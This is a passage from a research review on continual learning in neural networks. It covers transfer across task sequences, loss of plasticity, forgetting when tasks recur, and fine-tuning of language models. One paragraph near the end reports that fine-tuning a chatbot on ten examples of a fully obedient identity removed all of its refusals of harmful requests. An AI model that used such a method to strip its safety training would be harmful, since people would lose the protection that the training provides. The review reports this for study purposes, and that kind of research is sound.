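These studies date from 2021 to 2023 and used small networks and at most 30 tasks. Later work shows that their numbers depend heavily on the tasks. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) repeated the 20-task robot sequence with updated versions of the tasks. The transfer predicted from pairs fell from 0.46 to −0.06, so even the most helpful earlier task slowed learning slightly on average. Transfer under naive training was lower still, at −0.21.

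Chains did much better when the tasks were different modes of one video game. Naive training had a transfer of 0.73 over ten modes of Space Invaders, against a predicted 0.70, and 0.64 over seven modes of Freeway, against a predicted 0.67. CompoNet, the method Malagón and colleagues propose, keeps a frozen module for every old task and lets each new module combine their outputs. It reached 0.80 on Freeway, which suggests a network can gain more from several earlier tasks together than from the best one alone.

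Task similarity also mattered in *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), where networks learned to reproduce the behaviour of physical and mathematical systems. Connections that passed on earlier features helped when the systems in a sequence were closely related, but gave no clear advantage in a sequence of four different systems.

However, tasks that look alike to a person don't always help each other. Over the 20 kitchens in *MEAL*, naive training had a transfer of −0.32 on the easiest layouts and −0.59 on the hardest. The best result for any method was 0.04. *MEAL* has no table of transfer between pairs of kitchens, so it is unclear whether the kitchens interfere even in pairs or whether the harm builds up along the sequence. *Reset & Distill* (2024) also found that negative transfer is pervasive in continual reinforcement learning. Its remedy combines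 resetting with distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of short and long sequences. An agent moves around a grid and combines objects to make a target object. It trains in stages, each with its own set of room layouts and recipes. With only two stages, more variety in the first let the agent begin the second at close to its previous success rate.

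Over ten stages, the most varied training was no longer the best. With 16 layouts and 16 recipes per stage, the success rate at the end of a stage rose from 0.69 in the first to 0.94 in the tenth. With 256 of each, the agent still began every stage close to where it had finished the previous one, but its success rate barely rose, from 0.79 at the end of the third stage to 0.81 at the end of the tenth. The measure that made variety look helpful across one change can't detect this plateau, because an agent that has stopped improving also begins each stage where it left off.

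The same agent improved from 0.77 to 0.93 on the first stage's tasks without practising them. It seems to have kept learning what the stages had in common while learning less of what was specific to each new one. Seth and colleagues didn't train a new agent on each stage for comparison, and a stage with 256 layouts and recipes contains far more to learn, so some of the plateau may reflect difficulty rather than harm from earlier training. Most settings in the ten-stage experiments also had only three runs. But the plateau persisted with larger networks, with replay and with a method designed to preserve plasticity, and also appeared in a separate physics simulation. Seth and colleagues suspect that the features an agent learns first bias everything it learns later.

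## Losing the ability to learn after many tasks

Over a long sequence, a network can lose plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, even if it forgets nothing. Suppose a network scores 70% on its 500th task right after training on it and still scores 70% at the end of the sequence, while a fresh network trained only on that task scores 90%. The first network hasn't forgotten any of the task, but it never learned it as well as the fresh network did.

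A two-task experiment can miss this loss of learning ability, because a small amount of earlier training often helps later learning. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that the loss is often severe after many tasks but may not occur after a few.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes networks that can no longer fit new data from networks that fit the data but generalize poorly to new examples. Poor generalization can appear after a single earlier stage of training. In work by Ash and Adams, networks that first trained on part of a dataset could end up much less accurate than networks that trained on all of it from the start. Networks with separate readouts can also fail to generalize on their second task. The gradual loss of the ability to fit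 new data takes much longer experiments to detect.

### Thousands of image tasks

Dohare and colleagues built a long sequence of tasks from ImageNet. Each task was to tell apart two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as cats and houses, which allows about half a million tasks. For each task, a six-layer network made 250 training passes through 1,200 small images and then classified 200 new ones. The network kept its weights from one task to the next, except in the output layer, which the experimenters reset each time. The average difficulty of the tasks stayed the same throughout the sequence, so a lasting fall in accuracy on new tasks meant the network was learning less well.

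An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. The lower figure is about the accuracy of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and works directly from the pixels.

The decline depended on the step size, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Of the three step sizes in the published results, the largest gave the best accuracy on the first two tasks, but its accuracy then fell and ended below the linear network's. With the two smaller step sizes, accuracy rose at first, then fell and ended slightly above the linear network's. Someone who chose the step size from a two-task experiment would have picked the worst of the three for a long sequence.

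In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues added the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time. Up to 40 classes, the network did better than one retrained from scratch on the same classes. After that it fell behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting couldn't explain the gap, because they kept training the network on all the old images. An experimenter who stopped after eight of the 20 stages would have seen only the benefit of earlier training.

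### Shuffled digits and a walking robot

A sequence of 800 shuffled-digit tasks produced a similar rise and fall. The decline was greatest in small networks, but even networks with 10,000 units per layer lost some plasticity within 150 tasks. The decline also occurred when the shuffling changed only once every million images.

In reinforcement learning, Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk forwards, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. With PPO, a standard algorithm, the robot walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. (In *MEAL*'s cooperative kitchens, the decline was much smaller.)

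The robot also failed when the friction never changed. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Experiments with this kind of robot typically stop at 3 million steps, before the collapse. According to Dohare and colleagues, the agent forgot a good way of walking and then couldn't relearn it.

### Inactive units, large weights and lost curvature

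The learning algorithm is the same on the first task and the thousandth, so the cause of the decline must be in the weights. A newly initialized network has small random weights, and training gradually removes several of their advantages.

Some units stop responding. A ReLU, the most common type of unit in these experiments, outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If this happens for every example, the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, so training can't change them. In the shuffled-digit tests, up to 25% of units had stopped responding after 800 tasks. The outputs of the remaining units also became more alike, so the network had fewer distinct features for the next task.

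The weights also tend to grow. Many networks have normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing between layers. In such a network, multiplying the weights by a constant can leave the output unchanged, so an update of a given size has less effect when the weights are large. Lyle and colleagues express this as an effective learning rate. If η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector, the effective rate is

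η/‖θ‖² for ordinary gradient descent, and η/‖θ‖ for optimizers such as Adam,

which adjust for the size of the gradient. When the weights double in length, the effective rate falls to a quarter with gradient descent and to half with Adam, although the experimenter hasn't changed any setting.

Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, argue that such changes are aspects of one problem, a loss of useful curvature. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how the loss curves as the weights change. Each of its eigenvalues gives the curvature in one direction, and a value near zero means the loss is almost flat in that direction. In a sequence of ImageNet tasks, an ordinary network had many directions with clearly positive curvature at the start of task 50, but only a few by task 300.

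Their theory uses a simplified network whose error can be split into independent parts, each with its own eigenvalue λ. After K steps of gradient descent on the squared error, the fraction of a part that remains is

(1 − ηλ)^K.

After 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, less than 0.01% of the error along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.1 remains, compared with 99% of the error along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.0001. The network can therefore learn a new task in the time available only if most of the error lies in directions with enough curvature.

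In their experiments, the collapse in curvature came before the failure to learn, and remedies designed for different problems all prevented it. This fits their account but doesn't prove that lost curvature is the cause, because each remedy also changes other properties of the network. Explanations based on units and weights are incomplete. In Dohare and colleagues' shuffled-digit tests, dropout increased the loss of plasticity even though the number of dead units, the size of the weights and the variety of features were similar to those in ordinary training.

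### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues propose a remedy called continual backpropagation, which replaces little-used units with new random ones throughout training. After each ordinary training step, the algorithm carries out these operations in every hidden layer:

1. Update each unit's utility, a running average of its contribution to the next layer. The new utility is 0.99 times the old one, plus 0.01 times the size of the unit's output multiplied by the sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights.
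2. Count the units that are older than a set number of updates. Younger units are exempt from replacement.
3. Multiply this count by a small replacement rate and add the result to a running total.
4. When the total exceeds 1, replace the eligible unit with the lowest utility and subtract 1 from the total. The new unit gets random incoming weights, drawn as they were before training began, and outgoing weights of zero.

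A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so the unit has no effect on the network's output until training changes them. Its utility also starts at zero, so without the exemption the algorithm might replace it again immediately. The algorithm replaces units slowly. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the last hidden layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 0.00001, so the algorithm replaced about one unit in that layer every 200 updates.

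Continual backpropagation maintained plasticity over 5,000 ImageNet tasks and prevented the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, its final accuracy was only slightly higher than a fresh network's, but it reached its best accuracy in ten passes through the data instead of about 125. Resetting the whole network before each task would also preserve plasticity, but the network would learn each new task more slowly.

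The algorithm doesn't address forgetting. It measures utility on current data, so it may replace a unit that is useful only for an old task. Dohare and colleagues suggest that a longer-term measure of utility might help. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an October 2026 episode of Sequoia Capital's podcast, Richard Sutton, one of the researchers, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm. The 2024 experiments don't test this claim, because the networks were either still trained on the old data or evaluated only on the current task.

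### Weight decay and normalization

The network that fell to 77% on ImageNet was trained without weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. When Dohare and colleagues added an L2 penalty, which has this effect, the network kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks. This is a strong reason to doubt that the steepest declines are typical of modern training.

But weight decay didn't solve the problem everywhere. The network that fell behind on CIFAR-100 already had an L2 penalty and batch normalization. On shuffled digits, the penalty reduced the loss of plasticity but didn't remove it. For the walking robot, the penalty had to be so strong that the agent got stuck with a mediocre way of walking.

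The evidence on normalization is more mixed. In the shuffled-digit experiment, it improved accuracy at first but made the later decline steeper. Prakash and colleagues cite work by Lyle and others in which layer normalization combined with an L2 penalty was highly effective. The effective learning rate may explain the difference. Normalization keeps signals in a useful range, but it also allows growing weights to slow learning, so over a long sequence it may work well only if something such as an L2 penalty limits the weights.

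### Abrupt and gradual change

In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) object that most experiments switch tasks abruptly, while change outside the laboratory is often gradual. In one of their tests, a small network had to memorize random labels for MNIST images, and each task assigned new labels to the same images. With abrupt changes, training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. An L2 penalty didn't help this network, but it kept a larger network's accuracy close to 100% on two other image datasets.

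Liu and Mou then blended each set of labels into the next. Halfway through each change, the training target gave every label the same probability. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when they divided each change into 50 small steps, but two large steps gave only partial protection. On synthetic text tasks, they mixed examples from the old and new tasks in changing proportions, which also preserved much of the network's ability to learn.

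Their explanation is that an abrupt change can leave the weights in a region where training settles on a poor solution. A small change moves the old solution only slightly, so training can follow it. They prove this for changes that slightly stretch or rotate the loss landscape, but changes in real data may alter it in other ways.

Networks can lose the ability to learn even when the input distribution changes gradually, without a complete change of task. In a small regression problem, Dohare and colleagues changed the input distribution by flipping one bit at a time, with long intervals between flips. Networks with six different activation functions all performed well at first and then got worse. These networks had only five hidden units, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

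A gradual stream could also preserve plasticity while increasing forgetting. In the linear model, many small turns can cause far more forgetting than one direct jump. Liu and Mou tested how well networks learned new tasks but not how well they retained old ones.

### Larger language models

Most studies of plasticity have used small networks, and many have used artificial tasks. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models of eight sizes on ordinary text in eight languages, one language at a time. Each task contained 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the sequence of languages repeated for up to 48 cycles.

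After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight languages. They measured how quickly its error fell and then discarded the copy. The test is therefore the same after every cycle, whereas tasks in the main sequence may differ in difficulty.

Earlier training at first helped most models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to learn it less efficiently. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues ran extra tests within some cycles and smoothed the results to estimate when each model's decline began. The table gives their estimates. Model size is the number of parameters (weights), excluding those that represent the vocabulary.

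| Model size | Turning point, in tasks | Turning point, in billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 |

A model that has passed its turning point may still learn better than it did after the first cycle. The 27-million-parameter model began to decline at about 80 billion tokens but didn't fall below its first-cycle level until 320 billion. The 5-million-parameter model began to decline before the first cycle ended at 40 billion tokens, so it was below its first-cycle level almost from the start. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues report that the largest model improved by more than 1.5% and began to decline later, but they report no point at which it fell below its first-cycle level. They compare each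 model with its own earlier performance, so a model could have declined and still learned Vietnamese faster than a fresh one.

The effects are small and hard to measure. For the 5-million-parameter model, the average error while learning Vietnamese was 1.7% higher when the preceding language was Russian than when it was English. This difference is as large as the biggest model's total improvement, which is why the extra tests were run only after languages with similar effects.

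### Why a later onset weakens short tests

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fit the turning points with the formula

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83,

where T is the number of tasks and P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model would therefore delay the turning point by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a turn after 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. They point out that this is consistent with work by Springer and others, in which models of that size were harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training.

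They conclude that larger models bring diminishing returns, but eight data points are too few to establish this firmly. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so the data don't rule out a delay that grows in proportion to model size. Individual models also fall far from the curve. The turning point came three times as late at 53 million parameters as at 39 million, and was the same at 83 million as at 53 million.

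If larger models decline later, a test of fixed length becomes less informative as models grow. After 30 tasks, all four of the smallest models had passed their turning points, and none of the four largest had. Someone who saw only those 30 tasks might conclude that larger models avoid the problem.

Longer tests also take a lot of computation. The formula predicts that a model ten times as large needs 6.7 times as many tokens to reach its turning point. Each token also takes about ten times as much computation, so the whole test takes about 67 times as much. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that one earlier study of models with more than a billion parameters evaluated plasticity over only eight tasks, which may be too few to show a decline even in small networks.

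These results are also relevant to the objections about training methods and abrupt change. All the models had weight decay and layer normalization, yet all eventually declined. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of the eight languages, they still lost plasticity. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its initial level after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. Changing tasks may therefore speed up the loss of plasticity, but it isn't necessary for it.

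None of the usual internal signs explained the decline. In the 106-million-parameter model, the weights shrank between the eighth and 20th cycles while learning got worse. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became almost inactive. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, the share of inactive units did not grow after the fifth cycle, even though learning kept getting worse.

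### A bottleneck in the readout

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, fine-tuned a pretrained model with half a billion parameters on three tasks in turn: mathematics problems in Chinese, programming, and general questions in French. Even with 20 passes through each dataset, plasticity loss was weak and hard to see in the training error.

In a longer run, Ren and colleagues trained models on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text and saved copies during training. Later copies were slower to learn mathematics, programming and general question answering, but they learned additional biomedical text as well as earlier copies did.

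Ren and colleagues trace part of the loss to the readout, which in a language model scores each possible token. During training, the error signal has to pass back through this layer to reach the rest of the network. If g is the difference between the correct answer and the model's predicted probabilities, and W is the matrix of readout weights, they measure transmission as the average of

‖Wᵀg‖² / ‖g‖².

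A lower value means an error of the same size sends a weaker signal to the earlier layers. During the biomedical training, transmission fell for the three unfamiliar tasks but not for biomedical text. Weight decay barely affected this decline. When Ren and colleagues restored the original readout before training on a new task, the models recovered part of their ability to learn. They generally recovered more where transmission had fallen further.

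Later copies of the model are compared here with the original pretrained model, not an untrained network. The original already knew some mathematics and programming, so the later copies may have learned these tasks more slowly partly because they had forgotten useful skills. This could also help explain why the decline appeared within 100 million tokens, while even the smallest models in the multilingual study took about 30 billion tokens to reach their turning points.

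## When forgetting shrinks with more tasks

A two-task experiment can also make continual learning look worse than it is. If old tasks keep returning, a network may forget most when it learns its second task and less with each later one, so an experiment that stops after two tasks would miss the improvement.

### Ten questions about the same images

Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, trained a standard image network on ten tasks in turn. Each task was a yes-or-no question about images of four or five objects, such as whether any object was red. In each stage after the first, half the training examples came from the new task and half came from the old tasks, divided equally among them. A stage ended only when accuracy reached 95% on every task so far. The researchers ran 180 such sequences, varying the tasks and their order.

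The network learned the second task more slowly than the first, and then needed at least as many examples to get task 1 back to 95% as it had needed to learn it originally. From the third task onwards, it needed fewer examples to learn each new task than the one before, and fewer each time to relearn old tasks. By the last few stages, learning a new task hardly affected performance on task 1.

The counts for old tasks partly reflect the experiment's design. The researchers tested the network only after each full pass through 45,000 examples. Task 1 accounted for 22,500 of these in the second stage but 2,500 in the tenth, so the smallest count they could record fell by a factor of nine.

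Another of their tests avoids this problem. At the start of each stage, they copied the network and trained the copy on the new task alone. They then described its accuracy on each old task by

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 · α · e^(−βt),

where t is the number of training batches on the new task, α is the initial strength of the memory, β is the rate of forgetting, and the first 0.5 is the score from guessing. If α is 0.9, accuracy starts at 95%. After ten batches, it is 67% if β is 0.1 and 87% if β is 0.02.

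The network forgot a task more slowly each time it practised that task again. Except for the first two tasks, it also forgot tasks more slowly the later they came in the sequence. After a single stage of training on each, it forgot the eighth task more slowly than the fourth, so practice on the task itself can't explain the whole improvement.

In the usual protocol, a network trains on each task once, with no later practice. Here, old tasks made up half of every later stage, and all their data remained available. The main experiment therefore measures how much practice a network needs to keep old skills, while the copies show how fast it loses them during one new task. Neither measures how much a network would retain after many tasks without practice.

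The tasks also used the same images and the same form of question. When Davidson and Mozer mixed questions about colour, shape and texture in one sequence, the interference between the first two tasks almost disappeared, and the results for later tasks were much the same as before. They conclude that the benefit comes mainly from learning to process images in general, not from similarity between the questions.

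### Hundreds of tasks with returning classes

In *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022) tested much longer sequences without guaranteeing practice on old classes. Their framework, SCoLe, builds each task from a few randomly drawn classes, so old classes return in new combinations. The network has one readout for all classes and stores no old examples. With ten digits and two per task, each digit returns every five tasks on average.

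A network that remembers only the current pair of digits scores 20% on all ten, and the networks seemed to accumulate no knowledge over the first few tasks. But over 500 tasks, accuracy in most versions climbed to about the level of joint training, 99%. It also rose on five other image datasets, in sequences of 500 or 1,000 tasks. Joint training is a less demanding comparison on the harder datasets, reaching only 40% on CIFAR-100.

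Accuracy can rise even if every task causes forgetting. With two of the ten digits in each task, the change in overall accuracy is

0.2 × (average gain on the two current digits) − 0.8 × (average loss on the other eight).

If the two current digits each gain 40 points and the other eight each lose 5, overall accuracy rises by 4 points. A forgetting score would measure only the losses. In the digit experiment, the loss per task also shrank as the sequence went on.

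Ordinary tests miss some of the accumulation. In another experiment, Lesort and colleagues trained a network on five CIFAR-100 classes and then on unrelated tasks, made from other classes with their pixels shuffled. Accuracy on the original task collapsed while the network trained on the others, even when the original task returned every five tasks. They also measured accuracy after one training pass through the old data. By this measure, the network lost knowledge only slowly when the original task never returned, and gained knowledge when it did.

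### How often a class returns

Recurrence helped much less when it was rare. Lesort and colleagues gave CIFAR-100 classes very different chances of appearing in each task and compared networks of five widths. The table gives accuracy over the last 100 of 1,000 tasks.

| Chance of appearing in a task | Expected appearances in 1,000 tasks | Narrowest network | Widest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 100 or more | 41.4% | 45.9% |
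| 1–10% | 10–100 | 15.4% | 32.0% |
| 0.1–1% | 1–10 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.01–0.1% | At most 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A wider network helped most with classes that returned occasionally. Masking the outputs for absent classes also made accumulation more reliable, because it kept the network from learning to rule those classes out. So did removing momentum, which carries updates from the previous task into the next. Training longer on each task helped up to a point, after which the network forgot more than it learned.

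Lesort and colleagues also tried replaying only the classes that returned about once every 10 to 100 tasks. Over 2,500 tasks, this took 5,320 class replays, compared with 193,445 if they had replayed every absent class. It worked better than random replay with the same amount of computation, though the evidence for the difference was modest (p = 0.04).

The gains depended on classes continuing to appear. When half the classes stopped appearing after 500 tasks, the network forgot them slowly, over several hundred tasks. But when new classes completely replaced the old ones, the network forgot the old ones much as networks do in ordinary experiments, and it learned the new classes less easily than it had learned the first set.

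### The same data in a different order

Erden (2026), in *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition*, isolates the effect of recurrence by reordering the same 200 blocks of five MNIST images, with 20 blocks for each digit. The table gives final accuracy for a plain network, synaptic intelligence (SI, a regularization method similar to EWC), and a replay method that stores 80 images.

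| Schedule | Plain network | SI | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits return in a fixed cycle | 66.1% | 87.9% | 91.1% |
| All blocks in random order | 58.4% | 82.9% | 88.6% |
| Four runs per digit, about 45 blocks apart | 18.0% | 61.9% | 87.6% |
| One run per digit, with no return | 10.0% | 10.4% | 75.4% |

Without recurrence, the plain network and SI did no better than guessing. Erden's system, which doesn't use gradient descent, scored 66.1% on that schedule.

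Erden objects that high accuracy under regular recurrence may reflect fast relearning more than retention. To separate the two, Erden measured how much of the accuracy on a digit remained when the digit next appeared. On the fixed cycle, SI kept 29% over the first three visits to each digit, but 75% over the whole run. The plain network kept 10% and 41%. The objection is sound for the early visits, but retention between visits improved with practice. With long gaps, it improved much less, from 17% to 29% for SI and from 1% to 5% for the plain network.

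Recurrence can also change which method looks best. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (Tscheschner, Veas and Masana, 2025) compared twelve methods on CIFAR-100, all without stored images. The network first learned 50 classes, then either ten tasks of five new classes each or 99 small tasks in which any class had a 15% chance of appearing. Average accuracy under naive training rose from 14.2% without recurrence to 36.2% with it. MAS moved from joint tenth place to third, while PRAKA, the best method without recurrence, fell to seventh.

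The two versions also differ in the number and size of their tasks, so recurrence may not explain the whole change. Masking mattered, as it did in SCoLe, because without it naive training, EWC and MAS all became strongly biased towards recent classes and their accuracy collapsed.

### Forgetting curves in reinforcement learning

Repetition can slow forgetting even with only two tasks. In *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Speckmann and Eimer (2025) trained an agent to cross a small grid with obstacles until it succeeded 80% of the time. They then trained it on an empty grid until its success rate on the first task fell to 10% or less, and repeated the cycle.

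In six of the ten runs, the agent took longer to forget the first task as the cycles continued. In the other four, its rate of forgetting stayed steady across cycles. The runs differed only in their random seeds. An experiment with a single switch between the tasks could not have distinguished these two patterns.

Slower forgetting did not make repetition schedules designed for people more effective. Over 15 tasks, Speckmann and Eimer tried Leitner and SuperMemo, which repeat poorly learned material more often. Neither reliably beat choosing tasks at random or by the agent's prediction errors. One possible reason is that tasks help each other unequally. Learning to unlock a door helped the agent with a related task that also involved fetching the key, but training on the related task helped less with unlocking. Schedules that treat each task separately can't use this difference.

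### What relearning speed reveals

All these experiments bring old tasks back, and accumulation is easiest when those tasks are easy to relearn. Close similarity between tasks helps less consistently. Training on the empty grid didn't help the agent with the obstacles, and training on shuffled images is poor preparation for ordinary ones, yet both studies found signs of accumulation.

Relearning speed can show that knowledge survives even when accuracy is no better than chance. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then on another. After a model switched from German to French, its accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as with scrambled input. It then relearned German to 70% accuracy in 14% fewer steps than a model trained only on French, and 13% fewer than one that had started with English. Most of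 the advantage came from the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound.

A language model can also retain traces of individual facts. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught invented facts to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then trained it on others until it had partly forgotten the first set. The model relearned those facts faster than facts whose names and answers it had seen but never connected. Earlier learning saved about 18% of the updates needed for a completely new fact. Learning a wrong answer to the same question gave no advantage, so familiarity with the question doesn't explain the saving.

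These savings are modest, and a system that must relearn a task still needs most of the original training. Relearning is not always quick, as the repeated robot tasks in *Continual World* showed. In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026), a simulated electrical network was retrained on its first task after learning a conflicting one. It recovered most of its performance but did not reach the original minimum loss with the same amount of training.

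Old knowledge can become accessible again without relearning. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on data about new people whose answers overlapped only with B's. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then declined permanently.

Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift of all the model's internal representations in the same direction, which favours answers common among the new facts. Because of normalization, training undoes much of this shift once the model has learned the new facts individually. But changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting decline. A test during the collapse would therefore overstate the loss, and one during the recovery would miss the later decline. When the new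 answers overlapped with both old sets, recall fell slowly without collapsing first.

A model can also recover from forgetting when tasks repeat in a fixed order. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model with a billion parameters on 100 news articles, cycling through them five times in the same order. During the second cycle, the loss on the first article rose until about the 60th article and then fell, undoing more than half of the forgetting before the article returned. This did not happen when the order was shuffled in each cycle, and the effect was much weaker in the smallest model tested. Over the last four cycles, the average loss on the next article, measured just before training on it, was 1.03 in the fixed order and 1.51 with shuffling. The linear theory favours random orders, but its guarantees concern the loss over all tasks, while this measure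 covers only the article about to appear.

### Recurrence outside the laboratory

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) notes that standard class-incremental benchmarks still present each class without repetition. This is harsher than the conditions a factory inspection system faces, since common defects appear every week. But SCoLe's default setting, in which every class is equally likely to return, may be too easy, because real systems also encounter rare defects. SCoLe's networks retained almost nothing about classes that appeared fewer than ten times in 1,000 tasks.

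In a natural stream, the amount of recurrence also depends on where the experimenter draws the task boundaries. Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, divided 40 weeks of internet traffic into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days. Measured forgetting changed substantially, even though the data, model and training budget stayed the same. A weekly pattern occurs within every one of these tasks, so the model keeps training on it. A pattern that returns every two months is absent from several 9-day tasks in a row. The study didn't vary how often patterns recur in the data, so it doesn't establish how much natural repetition reduces forgetting.

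Recurrence also matters less when an organization can keep its old data. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) uses wildlife photographs in the order the cameras took them. Because ecologists can archive labelled images, the researchers train on the full historical record at each interval and don't rely on a species reappearing. But even constant training on old data may not preserve a model's ability to learn, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found with their multilingual models.

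## Fine-tuning pretrained models on one new task and on many

Large language models first learn from vast amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then usually adapt them to a particular purpose by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning on a single new task therefore has the same two stages as a two-task experiment, with pretraining as task A and the new task as task B. Experimenters measure forgetting by testing general abilities, such as mathematics or following instructions, before and after fine-tuning.

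Fine-tuning on one new task can leave a model's general abilities almost intact. In *Little by Little*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on programming exercises. Its score on a programming test rose from 38.4% to 47.6%, while its score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, stayed at about 63.5%. None of the subject scores they list fell by more than 2 points. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and adds to each weight matrix the product of two much smaller trainable matrices.

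Pretraining gives a model a huge number of examples of its general abilities, while a fine-tuned skill may rest on a few thousand. A model could therefore keep its general abilities through ten rounds of fine-tuning and still lose the skill it learned in the first. Experiments that train a model on a sequence of new tasks should measure forgetting of pretrained abilities and forgetting of earlier new tasks separately.

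### Why scale and pretraining reduce interference

Andrew Lampinen's essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers overestimated interference because they trained small networks on many tasks. In wider networks, the gradients of different tasks are sparser and closer to perpendicular, so learning one task disturbs the others less. Pretrained models forget less than models trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with size. Lampinen also suggests that larger models better retain what they have learned about a rare pattern until it next appears.

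Common training practices probably help too. Developers often add an intermediate stage so that the data changes less abruptly, penalize movement away from the original model, or train only a small number of weights. Lampinen sees positive transfer as the weaker point of current language models, since they have learned a huge number of tasks but still don't learn new domains as efficiently as one might hope.

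Lampinen's main evidence is that training language models in stages works. But the essay lists only about four stages, and developers can choose the data and settings for each one, test the result and try again. This shows that large models can still work well after a few big, closely supervised changes, but it is weaker evidence about training on hundreds of tasks. Models can also lose plasticity at scale, as they did in the multilingual experiments.

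Some of the forgetting that remains may be a loss of access to knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on one new task, answering questions about 20,000 other people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the model still held the facts, they retrained copies of it on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Copies taken during the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and copies taken at the end of the new task recovered to 96%.

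Safety training can disappear and return in the same way. One chatbot resisted every harmful request in a test. After Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned it on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, it resisted none. After further fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals, it resisted about 99%.

The 4% of answers that were not recovered could matter more in a longer sequence. If each further task removed another 4% of the remaining facts, only 44% would be recoverable after 20 tasks.

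### The case for on-policy training

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers written by people or by another model. On-policy training instead uses answers that the current version of the model generates. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model answers a question several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) and *Retaining by Doing* (Howard Chen and others, 2025) argue that on-policy data explain why reinforcement learning forgets less. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld and others, 2026) then applied the idea to learning from demonstrations. In its method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the model first answers a question. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that is also given the demonstration. The model learns to match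 the teacher's prediction for each next word of that answer.

The argument for on-policy data relies on a measure of how far a model's behaviour has moved. If π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one, their divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = the average of log[π(answer)/π₀(answer)] over answers drawn from π.

Many models can solve the same new task, and some are much closer to the starting model than others. The table gives an invented example for one question.

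| | Starting model | Ideal reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the model's usual style | 20% | 95% | 0% |
| Correct, in the demonstrator's style | 1% | 5% | 100% |
| Wrong | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Divergence from the starting model | 0 | 1.6 | 4.6 |

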